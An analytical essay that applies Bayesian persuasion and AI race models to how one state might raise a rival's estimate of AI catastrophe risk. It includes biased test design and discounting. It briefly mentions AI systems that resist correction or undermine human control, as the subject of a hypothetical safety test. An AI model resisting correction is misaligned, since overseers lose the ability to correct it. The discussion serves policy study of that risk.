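# Bayesian persuasion as a strategy for raising a rival's estimate of AI risk

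## What it means to raise a rival's estimate of AI risk

Bayesian persuasion is the part of game theory that deals with influence through evidence. One party, the sender, wants another, the receiver, to act in a certain way. The sender cannot pay or threaten the receiver, but it can decide what the receiver will find out, for instance by choosing which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this often works even on a receiver that reasons correctly and knows the sender is trying to steer it, provided the sender gives up the power to tamper with the results.

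The theory may bear on the competition between states to build advanced AI. Each of two rival states might lose control of the systems it builds, and an accident in either country could harm both. A government that takes this danger seriously has a reason to want its rival to do the same, because a more frightened rival may slow down. It also has a competitive reason, since a rival that slows down falls behind. The problem has become practical now that the U.S. and Chinese governments are discussing AI risk, with plans for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

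### The danger both sides share

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the systems would need abilities that could seriously undermine human control, a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a slightly wider definition, which covers people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it in pursuit of their own goals.

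Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Today's systems sometimes use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, but the Singapore document treats this as evidence about components of the problem, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of permanently losing control. If everyone already agreed on the probability, a sender would have little room to change a rival's estimate.

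The danger from AI is a matter between states because it extends beyond whoever causes it. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race or pause, and they treat uncontrolled AI as a public cost that falls on both the developer and the rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) similarly model two firms whose profits both end permanently if a disaster occurs. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In both models, the players' choice between racing and restraint depends heavily on how bad or how likely the disaster is. Roussel and colleagues add that states act on the danger as they perceive it, so a sender could influence a state's choice by changing that perception.

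### A running example

Neither of these models includes a sender who chooses the evidence, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's model doesn't include a race. A small example can combine a sender and a race. Its numbers are illustrative and not based on any estimate of the actual stakes.

Suppose the danger is either real, in which case building advanced AI at full speed will end in loss of control, or manageable, in which case ordinary precautions will contain it. Nobody knows for certain which is true, and the receiver's prior, the probability it gives to the danger being real before it sees any new evidence, is 0.10. The receiver can race, which means developing AI as fast as it can with ordinary precautions, or it can slow down. Slowing down is the baseline, with a payoff of 0. Racing has a payoff of 3 if the danger is manageable and −7 if it is real.

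| | Danger manageable | Danger real |
|---|---|---|
| Race | +3 | −7 |
| Slow down | 0 | 0 |

Write p for the receiver's probability that the danger is real. On average, racing is then worth

3 × (1 − p) − 7 × p = 3 − 10p.

At the prior of 0.10 this comes to 2, so the receiver races. The value shrinks as p grows and reaches zero at p = 0.30, which is the receiver's action threshold. At 0.30 or more it slows down. (At exactly 0.30 it is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, and the example follows them.)

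For any gain G and loss L, the threshold is G ÷ (G + L), so a sender could also try to change how the receiver sees the stakes. A receiver that came to see the loss as 27 instead of 7 would slow down at a probability of 0.10, without changing its estimate of how likely the danger is. Roussel and colleagues fix the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent and ask how large the loss must look before a state prefers to pause. The example here fixes the stakes and varies the probability, because tests and incident reports are mostly evidence about whether a danger exists.

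The loss of 7 also depends on what the receiver expects the sender to do. If the receiver expected the sender to keep racing, slowing down would protect it less, because an accident abroad would still hurt it. If slowing down saved it only 3, the threshold would rise to 0.50. A state that speeds up its own AI development while trying to raise its rival's estimate of the risk therefore makes persuasion harder.

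### How evidence moves the estimate

A signal is any test, report or message whose content depends, at least partly, on whether the danger is real. Suppose the sender designs a test of whether its most advanced systems resist correction. The test raises an alarm with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and with probability 0.2 if it is manageable. The receiver knows these figures. When it sees the result it revises its prior into a posterior, its probability after the evidence, and Bayes' rule is the formula for doing so consistently:

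posterior = (prior × chance of the alarm if the danger is real) ÷ (overall chance of the alarm).

The overall chance of an alarm is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.27. The posterior after an alarm is 0.09 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.33, which is above the threshold, so the receiver slows down. Without an alarm, the posterior is 0.01 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.014, and the receiver races with more confidence than before.

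An alarm's strength depends on how much more likely it is when the danger is real than when it is manageable. Here it is 4.5 times as likely. To raise this receiver's estimate from 0.10 to exactly 0.30, an alarm has to be 27/7, or roughly 3.9, times as likely. A weaker alarm still raises the estimate, but the receiver keeps racing.

The two possible posteriors, 0.33 and 0.014, average to the receiver's prior of 0.10 when weighted by how often each occurs. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction Bayes' rule places on a sender, who can produce any distribution of posteriors with that average. A sender who wants to raise a rival's estimate with evidence therefore has to accept some chance of lowering it. A receiver who knows that a test always gives an alarming result learns nothing from that result.

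Bayesian persuasion assumes that the sender can commit in advance to how it will produce and report the evidence, so that the receiver sees the true result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of medical research, where the major journals will consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Of the model's assumptions, this one fits two rival governments worst, because no comparable authority stands over them.

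### Two motives for the same warning

The sender would like the receiver to slow down whether the danger is real or manageable. A slower rival lowers the risk to both countries in the first case and gives the sender a lead in the second. Opponents of slowing down at home warn about giving a rival that kind of lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, objected that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A Chinese official could make the same objection to a Chinese moratorium.

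Suppose the sender knows whether the danger is real but can offer only its word. A sender that cares only about the shared danger warns when the danger is real and otherwise keeps quiet, while a sender that wants the lead always warns. The receiver hears the same warning from both. If it thinks the two kinds of sender are equally likely, a warning raises its estimate from 0.10 to only 0.18, and it keeps racing. It would have to be about 74 percent sure beforehand that the sender was acting in good faith for the warning to raise its estimate to 0.30.

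Real governments are harder to read than this because they can hold both motives at once. An official may sincerely fear an accident and welcome the lead, and may not know which motive is stronger. So there may be no single hidden motive for the receiver to discover, even with excellent intelligence.

This suspicion is common. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, describes a Chinese state media commentary that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. On the American side, Semafor reported in May 2026 that even people who saw value in talks were wary of trusting China. The suspicion is sometimes justified. Former American officials told Chow (2026), for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a competitive benefit regardless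 of the talks' effect on safety.

The same doubt arises within a single country. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Leaders of rival firms backed him, but critics answered that government intervention could mainly protect the established firms and their profits. The fear and the commercial interest could both be genuine, and outsiders could not easily tell how much each motivated the appeal.

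### Towards the truth, or past it

A sender can raise a rival's estimate of AI risk towards the truth or past it. Nobody knows for certain whether the danger is real, so "the truth" here means the probability that a careful reasoner would reach with all the sender's evidence. If that probability is 0.40, a sender that moves its rival from 0.10 to 0.33 has informed the rival. If the probability is 0.05, the same move misleads the rival, which then gives up the gains of racing because of a fear the sender does not share.

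In a hundred situations like the example, the test would sound an alarm 27 times, and in 18 of those the danger would turn out to be manageable. The receiver allows for these false alarms, so an alarm raises its estimate of the risk to 0.33 rather than to certainty. The receiver gains from the test even if the sender built it for selfish reasons. Its average payoff is 2.09 if it races only when the test is silent, compared with 2.00 if it races regardless.

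Now suppose the sender can tamper with the report, and one time in four it reports an alarm when the test raises none. A receiver that takes every report at face value now sees an alarm 45 percent of the time and raises its estimate to 0.33 each time. Its average estimate rises from 0.10 to about 0.16, which honest evidence could never cause, and the receiver's average payoff falls to 1.57.

A receiver that suspects exactly this much tampering does better. It works out that an alarm should raise its risk estimate only to 0.20, so it races whatever the report and gets its old payoff of 2.00. Giving a message less weight because the sender would gain from being believed is called discounting, and it is the sensible response on these numbers. Trusting the sender too much lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.43, compared with only 0.09 for suspecting a sender that never tampers.

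A suspicious rival treats an honest sender that cannot prove its honesty the same as a dishonest one. When the danger is real, the rival therefore keeps racing and has an accident that harms them both.

A rival may discount evidence that comes from an interested party. In the example, the alarm persuades the receiver only if the receiver still believes, after allowing for everything the sender might have done to the result, that the alarm was at least 3.9 times as likely to reach it if the danger is real as if it is manageable.

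## Race models: what a leader gains when its rival is more afraid

In the running example, the receiver slows down once its estimate of the danger reaches 0.30, a threshold that follows from illustrative payoffs. Game theorists who model AI races derive such thresholds from how far apart the rivals are, how much the winner gains, and whether the other side is racing too. The other side's choice can matter more than the danger, because a frightened state may keep racing if it expects its rival to race.

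Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the first model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and safety slows it down: a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Teams skimp more on safety when they are more hostile to one another. At the greatest hostility, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model doesn't allow a disaster to be worse than a bitter enemy's success, so it leaves out anyone who fears disaster more. A sender who warned of losing control would be trying to create that greater fear of disaster.

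### Thresholds for the frontrunner and the laggard

Roussel and colleagues removed this limit. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, and C has no upper limit. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. A state that wins after pausing is always safe, but one that wins after racing loses control 15 percent of the time.

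In this model, a state that pauses puts safety first but can still win, though less often. The odds depend on the capability gap, Δ, and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost, B = 0.15 ÷ σ. If σ is 0.1 and the two states are equally capable, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

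Comparing the average payoffs of racing and pausing gives two thresholds for each state. Write L for the probability that the state would lose if both sides made the same choice. It prefers to pause

- against a rival that pauses, if C ≥ W × L × (1 − e^(−B)) ÷ 0.15 − 1;
- against a rival that races, if C ≥ 0.85 × W × L × (e^B − 1) ÷ 0.15 − 1.

With W at 1, so that the winner takes everything, and σ at 0.1, the lowest cost at which each state pauses is:

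| Capability gap | Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | Frontrunner, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | Laggard, if the frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The laggard needs to be more afraid than the frontrunner before it pauses, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Each needs to be far more afraid before it pauses if the other is racing.

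Roussel and colleagues sort the combinations into four strategic worlds. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. This happens at low costs, and most easily when the two are nearly equal in capability. In Trust, both would rather pause together than race together, but each races if it expects the other to. With equal capabilities, this world covers costs from 1.6 to 8.9. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. At a capability gap of 0.2, this happens at costs between 1.4 and 3.6. In Safe Harmony, the cost looks so high that both pause.

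All the thresholds fall when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W is 0.7, the equal states' thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A sender could therefore also make its rival more willing to pause by making defeat look less bad, without raising the rival's estimate of AI risk.

The 15 percent risk is a judgment that draws on surveys. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. They chose a figure in between and warn that all such estimates are very uncertain. The surveys also asked about the danger from advanced AI in general, whereas the model treats 15 percent as the extra danger from racing and puts the danger after a pause at zero. This probably makes pausing look better than it is.

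The same 15 percent also sets how much speed a racing state gains. Raising it would make racing both more dangerous and faster, so the formulas don't directly show what happens when only a rival's estimate of the risk goes up. Holding the speed gain fixed separates the two effects. If the states are equal, the winner takes everything and a catastrophe carries a loss of 1, the receiver pauses once it puts the risk of racing at 19 percent when the sender is pausing, or 47 percent when the sender is racing.

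*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the same group at KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, makes the case without formulas. It argues that the atomic bomb mainly endangered its targets, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would also threaten the state that built it. The essay doesn't claim that states already prefer to pause, since investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect to gain more from racing. It does argue that the perceived danger has risen since 2023, citing open letters, American polls, new safety institutes and an international declaration. This is weak evidence about what leaders in Beijing believe, which is what an American sender would need to know.

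### What the sender gains from a pause

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs to future work. A sender that warns its rival presumably starts out more worried than the rival, or wants to seem so. Each threshold depends only on a state's own estimate of C, so the formulas still work if the estimates differ. The following cases let them differ, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 as in the table.

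The sender gains most reliably in Subversion. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and both states put the cost at 2. The sender pauses, the laggard races, and the sender wins 62 percent of the time, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If new evidence raises the laggard's estimate of the cost to 4, the laggard pauses too. The sender's chance of winning rises to 88 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to zero. Trust is not much of an obstacle, because the sender's best choice is to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard only has to know how seriously the sender takes the danger.

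When the two states are equally matched, making the receiver more afraid helps but may not be enough to secure a joint pause. Suppose the sender puts the cost at 3 and the receiver puts it at 1. The receiver races whatever the sender does, so the sender races too. The sender's payoff is about −0.03, compared with 0.50 if both paused. Raising the receiver's estimate to 3 makes a joint pause stable, but joint racing remains stable as well. Each state will pause only if it thinks the other is at least 48 percent likely to do so. If both estimates rise to 6, that threshold drops to 13 percent, so a more frightened rival needs less confidence that the other side will pause.

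Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about verifying agreements. The worse a state thinks a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less certain it has to be that its rival is complying, so verification can be far from perfect.

A sender that doesn't believe its own warning also gains if the rival pauses. If two equals both put the cost at 1 and both race, each gets 0.28. If the receiver pauses and the sender races on, the sender gets 0.57. But a receiver that expects the sender to race on will pause only if it puts the cost at 8.9 or more, instead of 1.6. So a sender that plans to exploit the pause has to hide its plans or frighten its rival far more than a sender that is willing to pause too.

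### When the rival races anyway

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard pauses if C is high enough, even when it is racing a determined frontrunner. Other models have no such threshold.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most tasks, gets a payoff of A, and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk, whoever wins.

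If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating brings an average gain of (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and a loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each accelerates whatever the other does. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, and mutual restraint is stable. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the threshold for c is 1.6, so a sender that raises its rival's estimate of c from 1 to 2 makes restraint possible.

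If the rival is accelerating, the country incurs c whether or not it accelerates too, so c doesn't affect its choice and accelerating is always better. However frightened it becomes, it won't hold back alone, so mutual acceleration is stable at any level of risk.

The disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is about whether a state that pauses alone makes itself safer. In their model it does, because the cautious state sometimes wins, and its win ends the race without an accident. They concede that a real loser might carry on and build its own system. A great power seems unlikely to stop developing AI because its rival got there first, which favours the RAND version. But Abraham and colleagues concede that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one, in which case holding back alone would make a state somewhat safer.

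*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that the size of a shared catastrophe can have no effect on whether a state deploys now or waits. The catastrophe hits every player whoever deploys the system, so the harm cancels out when a player compares the two options. More danger only widens the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which rational states deploy although they expect to lose by it. The result depends on the winner taking almost the entire prize and on one state's restraint doing nothing to reduce the danger.

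Katzke and Futerman show how this reasoning might work for the United States. Suppose American leaders think building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If they regard Chinese military dominance as no better than a loss of control, building is the smaller risk. A Chinese sender could change this decision by raising their estimate of the chance of losing control above 20 percent. It could also convince them that China would hold back, lowering their estimate of the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10 percent. The second approach might be easier, and it involves no warning about AI.

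*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Raising an estimate from 5 to 15 percent would not slow down officials who would tolerate a 15 percent risk.

Fudenberg and Koh get a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by letting firms watch and respond to each other over time. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold. A leader that pauses starts to reduce the danger at once, and a follower adds none until it overtakes the leader. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is intermediate, a safer pace is also an equilibrium, and when it is high, the safer pace is the only one. A warning that raised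 both firms' estimates of the hazard from intermediate to high would therefore rule out racing as an equilibrium. This works less well if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

What a leader gains from a more fearful rival also depends on trust. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can't restart once they have stopped, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If each strongly suspects that the other is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though both know exactly how dangerous the technology is.

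### What a warning can cost the sender

Demonstrating danger usually demonstrates capability too. If the sender shows that its most advanced system resists correction, the rival also learns something about how advanced that system is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how such knowledge affects a race.

The model starts from Armstrong and colleagues' set-up with two states and adds luck. The state that performs better usually wins, and a parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how reliably. At m = 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. The analysis compares three settings. With no information, neither state knows even its own capability. With private information, each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. With public information, both states know both capabilities.

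Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information, because a state that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Public information can be safer or more dangerous than private information, since states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to win. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public information was safer than private information below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. Armstrong and colleagues had found that more information generally increased the danger. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the study that ran these simulations, limits their finding on public information to highly decisive races.

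A narrow capability gap can drastically reduce the leader's safety level. In the limiting case where the better performer always wins, that level is the gap divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a gap of 0.09 gives 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. These figures are artefacts of the model's assumption that taking no precautions makes disaster certain, but it is plausible that a narrower gap makes the leader less safe.

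The effect of a revealing test on the sender therefore depends on what its rival believed before. A rival that thought it was level and learns that it is far behind may compete less for that reason, in addition to being more afraid. A rival that thought it was hopelessly behind and learns that it is close may race harder, unless the extra fear outweighs that. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can't show which effect is larger, because everyone in it already knows how bad a disaster would be.

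The main historical example cited for a close race is Sputnik. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch of October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Hiding capabilities can also backfire. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proving that they had many, and the U.S. Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Both cases are better evidence that states speed up than that they cut safety.

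A sender's evidence can also make the race look more winnable. Estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, when scientists were still publishing key results openly. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending rose sharply. A convincing demonstration of dangerous AI might narrow a rival's uncertainty in the same way.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, though they think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. If they are right, an American warning would do little to reduce Chinese racing and might provoke it. Telling Beijing that superintelligence could overpower any government also tells it that the first country to control such a system would have that power.

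A frightened rival can also resort to sabotage instead of racing or pausing. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether China would sabotage American AI projects, by means ranging from cyberattacks on data centres to missile strikes. He estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays American development by at least six months. For people who prefer that outcome to an American race, he lists raising China's concern about the risks as a policy option. A sender that wanted to keep its lead would count the same outcome as a loss. Delaney adds that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

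### No race model has a persuader

No published race model seems to let one state choose what another learns about the danger. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the information is about capabilities, and the modellers decide who has it. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know the hazard. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, and they list differing perceptions as one possible extension.

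Two works on signalling come closer to modelling a state that warns its rival. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) deals with how developers can show good intentions. It notes that an earlier model by Stafford and Trager treats shared knowledge as an amount, and proposes modelling the choice of what to share and how. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), State A knows privately whether it would use a decisive lead in AI to violate State B's sovereignty. State A picks the size of a signal, and State B sees it and decides whether to start a preventive war. This would be close to a model of a warning if State B were uncertain about the danger of AI and chose between racing and pausing, but it would still lack a test whose result State A can't control.

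## The basic theory: designing a test that the rival will believe

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model adds a persuader, which the race models lack. The sender and the receiver share one prior, and neither knows the true state of the world. The sender first chooses a signal, defined as a set of possible results and the probability of each result in each state. The receiver sees both the result and the signal's design, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses the action that it expects to serve it best. Because the receiver knows the design and the sender cannot distort or hide the result, the receiver can always interpret what it sees.

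Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30 percent. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to a conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can raise that to 60 percent by choosing an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven innocent defendants.

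### One alarm in three

A state that wants its rival to slow down whether or not the danger is real is in the prosecutor's position. In the running example, the rival's prior is 0.10 and its action threshold is 0.30, so it never slows down without evidence. If the sender runs a test that is always right, the rival slows down 10 percent of the time, exactly when the danger is real.

The sender can do better with a test that errs in one direction. It keeps the alarm certain when the danger is real and lets it sound in some of the manageable cases too. Every false alarm makes the next alarm less convincing, so the sender can add them only until the estimate after an alarm has dropped to 0.30. If f is the chance of an alarm when the danger is manageable, that happens when

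0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × f) = 0.30,

which gives f = 7/27, or 25.9 percent. The overall chance of an alarm is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.259, or one in three.

| Test | Alarm if danger real | Alarm if manageable | Estimate after an alarm | Rival slows down | Rival's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | – | never | 2.00 |
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 10% of the time | 2.70 |
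| Test from the first section | 90% | 20% | 0.33 | 27% of the time | 2.09 |
| Sender's best test | 100% | 25.9% | 0.30 | 33% of the time | 2.00 |

In a hundred such situations, the best test raises about 33 alarms, of which 23 are false. The rival knows that 70 percent of alarms are false but slows down anyway, because at a 30 percent chance of danger the expected loss from racing equals the expected gain. Nobody has lied to the rival, but the test's design is biased, as it would be if a safety team counted even the faintest trace of a system resisting correction as an alarm.

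The averaging rule explains why the sender can't do better. The rival's posteriors must average to 0.10, and an alarm must raise its estimate to at least 0.30 to work, so working alarms can occur at most 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or a third, of the time. The best test reaches this limit, leaving the rival at 0.30 a third of the time and at 0 otherwise. No test raises the rival's estimate on average when both sides start from the same prior, though this changes with different priors, which the next section covers. The sender can still concentrate belief at the threshold, where it changes the rival's choice. The test that is always right wastes belief by raising the estimate to 1.00 when 0.30 would be enough. The test from the first section also wastes some, because a silent result leaves the rival at 0.014, which is too low to change its choice.

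Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features of the best test hold much more widely. The receiver is certain that it is choosing correctly when it does what the sender likes least, and is usually indifferent between two actions when it does something the sender prefers. They also show that no other way of communicating gives the sender a larger gain. So briefings, leaks and speeches could not achieve more than one in three with this rival, provided that it updates correctly and that they change only its beliefs.

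The ceiling is the prior divided by the threshold, so a higher threshold lowers it. The first section showed that a rival which expects the sender to keep racing might need an estimate of 0.50 before it slows down. Against that rival, the best test works only 20 percent of the time.

The last column of the table shows that the rival's average payoff is 2.00 with either the best test or no test, so the sender keeps the whole benefit of the information. The rival has no reason to refuse the evidence, but it also has no reason to go to any trouble for it, such as sending experts abroad or answering awkward questions about its own systems. A sender that needs the rival's cooperation therefore has to offer a more accurate test than the one it would otherwise choose.

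### Reading the best test off a graph

In most problems the best signal is harder to guess than it is here. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method for finding it uses a graph. The horizontal axis is the receiver's estimate, p, and the vertical axis is the sender's payoff after the receiver responds to that estimate. If the sender counts a slowdown as 1 and racing as 0, the graph for the running example is a step, with a payoff of 0 below 0.30 and 1 from 0.30 up.

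A string stretched tight over the top of the graph would trace its concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. In the example, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.30 and is flat after that. Its height at the prior is the best payoff the sender can get, which is one third at the example's prior of 0.10. The points where the envelope touches the graph on either side of the prior, here 0 and 0.30, are the posteriors the sender should aim for.

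One more formula turns those posteriors back into a test. The chance of a result in a given state is the posterior for that state after that result, times the overall chance of the result, divided by the prior for that state. The chance of an alarm when the danger is manageable is therefore 0.70 × ⅓ ÷ 0.90, or 25.9 percent again.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces the drawing to earlier work by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler on repeated games in which the players lack some information, and credits the version with a committed sender to Kamenica and Gentzkow.

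A sender gains from a test only where the string runs above the graph, so the gain depends on the graph's shape. The sender should reveal everything if the graph curves upwards everywhere, and nothing if it curves downwards everywhere. If the graph is a straight line, no test helps or hurts.

This matters because real governments can slow down a little. Suppose a rival cuts its pace by the square of its estimate, so that small risks hardly move it and large ones move it a lot. At an estimate of 0.10 it cuts its pace by 1 percent, whereas a test that is always right brings an average cut of 10 percent. If the rival instead cuts its pace by the square root of its estimate, it reacts strongly to small risks. It then cuts its pace by 32 percent without a test, and the same test lowers the average cut to 10 percent. A sender that wants only a slower rival should test in the first case and keep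 quiet in the second.

Silence is also best when the rival is already worried enough to slow down. If its prior were 0.35 instead of 0.10, for example, a test that was always right would send it back to racing 65 percent of the time. A competitive sender would then have a reason to block research that a careful observer would want done.

### When the sender shares the danger

So far the sender has wanted only a slowdown. The first section described two motives for a state to issue a warning, the shared danger and the lead, and the graph can include both.

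If a sender suffers when its rival races despite real danger, its best test depends on whether it gains or loses from a false alarm, in which the rival slows down although the danger is manageable. If the sender gains at all, because it pulls ahead, its best test is still the one with 25.9 percent false alarms. If it loses, perhaps because it would have shared in the medicines or trade from the rival's AI, its best test is the one that is always right. The size of the gain or loss doesn't change the best test in this example, so a state with a slight interest in the lead designs the same test as a state that cares about nothing else.

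Kamenica and Gentzkow get a similarly abrupt result for a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a well-meaning politician. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted mixture of the right policy and a fixed target of its own. The lobbyist commissions a study that reveals everything if the right policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half. They note that in practice industry-funded studies often favour the industry, and take this as a sign that the intended audience isn't fully rational, that sponsors can distort the results afterwards, or that the real payoffs differ from those in the model.

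Once the sender has committed, its motive no longer matters to the rival. A rival that knows the test's error rates can work out its posterior of 0.30 whether the sender is frightened, greedy or both. When the sender could offer only its word, the rival had to be about 74 percent sure that the sender was acting in good faith before a warning worked. Commitment makes that judgment unnecessary, which is its main attraction for two governments that don't trust each other.

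### A rival the sender doesn't know well

The best test leaves no margin for error. If the rival's prior is 0.09 instead of 0.10, an alarm raises its estimate to only 0.28, and it races every time. The test from the first section makes a slowdown about six percentage points less likely but would still work at a prior of 0.09. No American or Chinese official knows the other side's estimate to within a percentage point, so a sensible sender would choose a stronger test than the theory's best.

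Suppose the sender knows only that the rival's threshold for slowing down is between 0.20 and 0.40, with every value equally likely. An alarm that raises the rival's estimate to 0.30 sounds one time in three but makes the rival slow down only half the times it sounds, so the rival slows down 17 percent of the time. An alarm that raises the estimate to 0.40 sounds 25 percent of the time and always makes the rival slow down. Its false alarm rate is also lower, at one in six instead of about one in four.

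Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, solve the general problem for a receiver whose threshold is private and an unknown fact that can take many values instead of two. If one threshold is the most likely and others become steadily less likely on either side of it, the sender's graph is S-shaped, curving upwards and then downwards. The best signal then reveals every value below some cutoff exactly and lumps together all the values above it. Applied to AI, that would mean publishing precise results when a system turned out to be fairly safe and the same alarm in every other case. They also find that, under fairly mild conditions, a sender reveals less when it cares less about the receiver's welfare and when the receiver is easier to persuade.

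Rivals also make mistakes. The best test leaves the rival indifferent between two policies and relies on it choosing the one the sender wants, but a government in that position might choose either. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) analyses receivers that sometimes choose the worse option, and concludes that the less rational the receiver is, the more the sender has to reveal.

The rival may have evidence of its own. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend their model to this case, and their graphical method still works, although the graph is smoother and the receiver need not end up indifferent between its actions. They remark that a judge who has just seen an incriminating result would gain from even a little further investigation. A rival with capable AI laboratories could easily investigate further, and it has most reason to do so when an alarm is borderline. Suppose that after an alarm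 it runs its own test, as good as the one in the first section. Starting from an estimate of 0.30, it has a 41 percent chance of getting a second alarm and slowing down. Otherwise its estimate drops to 0.05 and it races. The sender's chance of getting the rival to slow down falls from one in three to 14 percent.

### What commitment would require of a state

The theory depends on the sender's commitment to the test. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) separates this assumption into three parts: the receiver knows what test the sender ran, the sender reports everything it learned, and the sender cannot fabricate a result. A government would therefore have to publish its protocol, do no private reruns and have no veto over the results.

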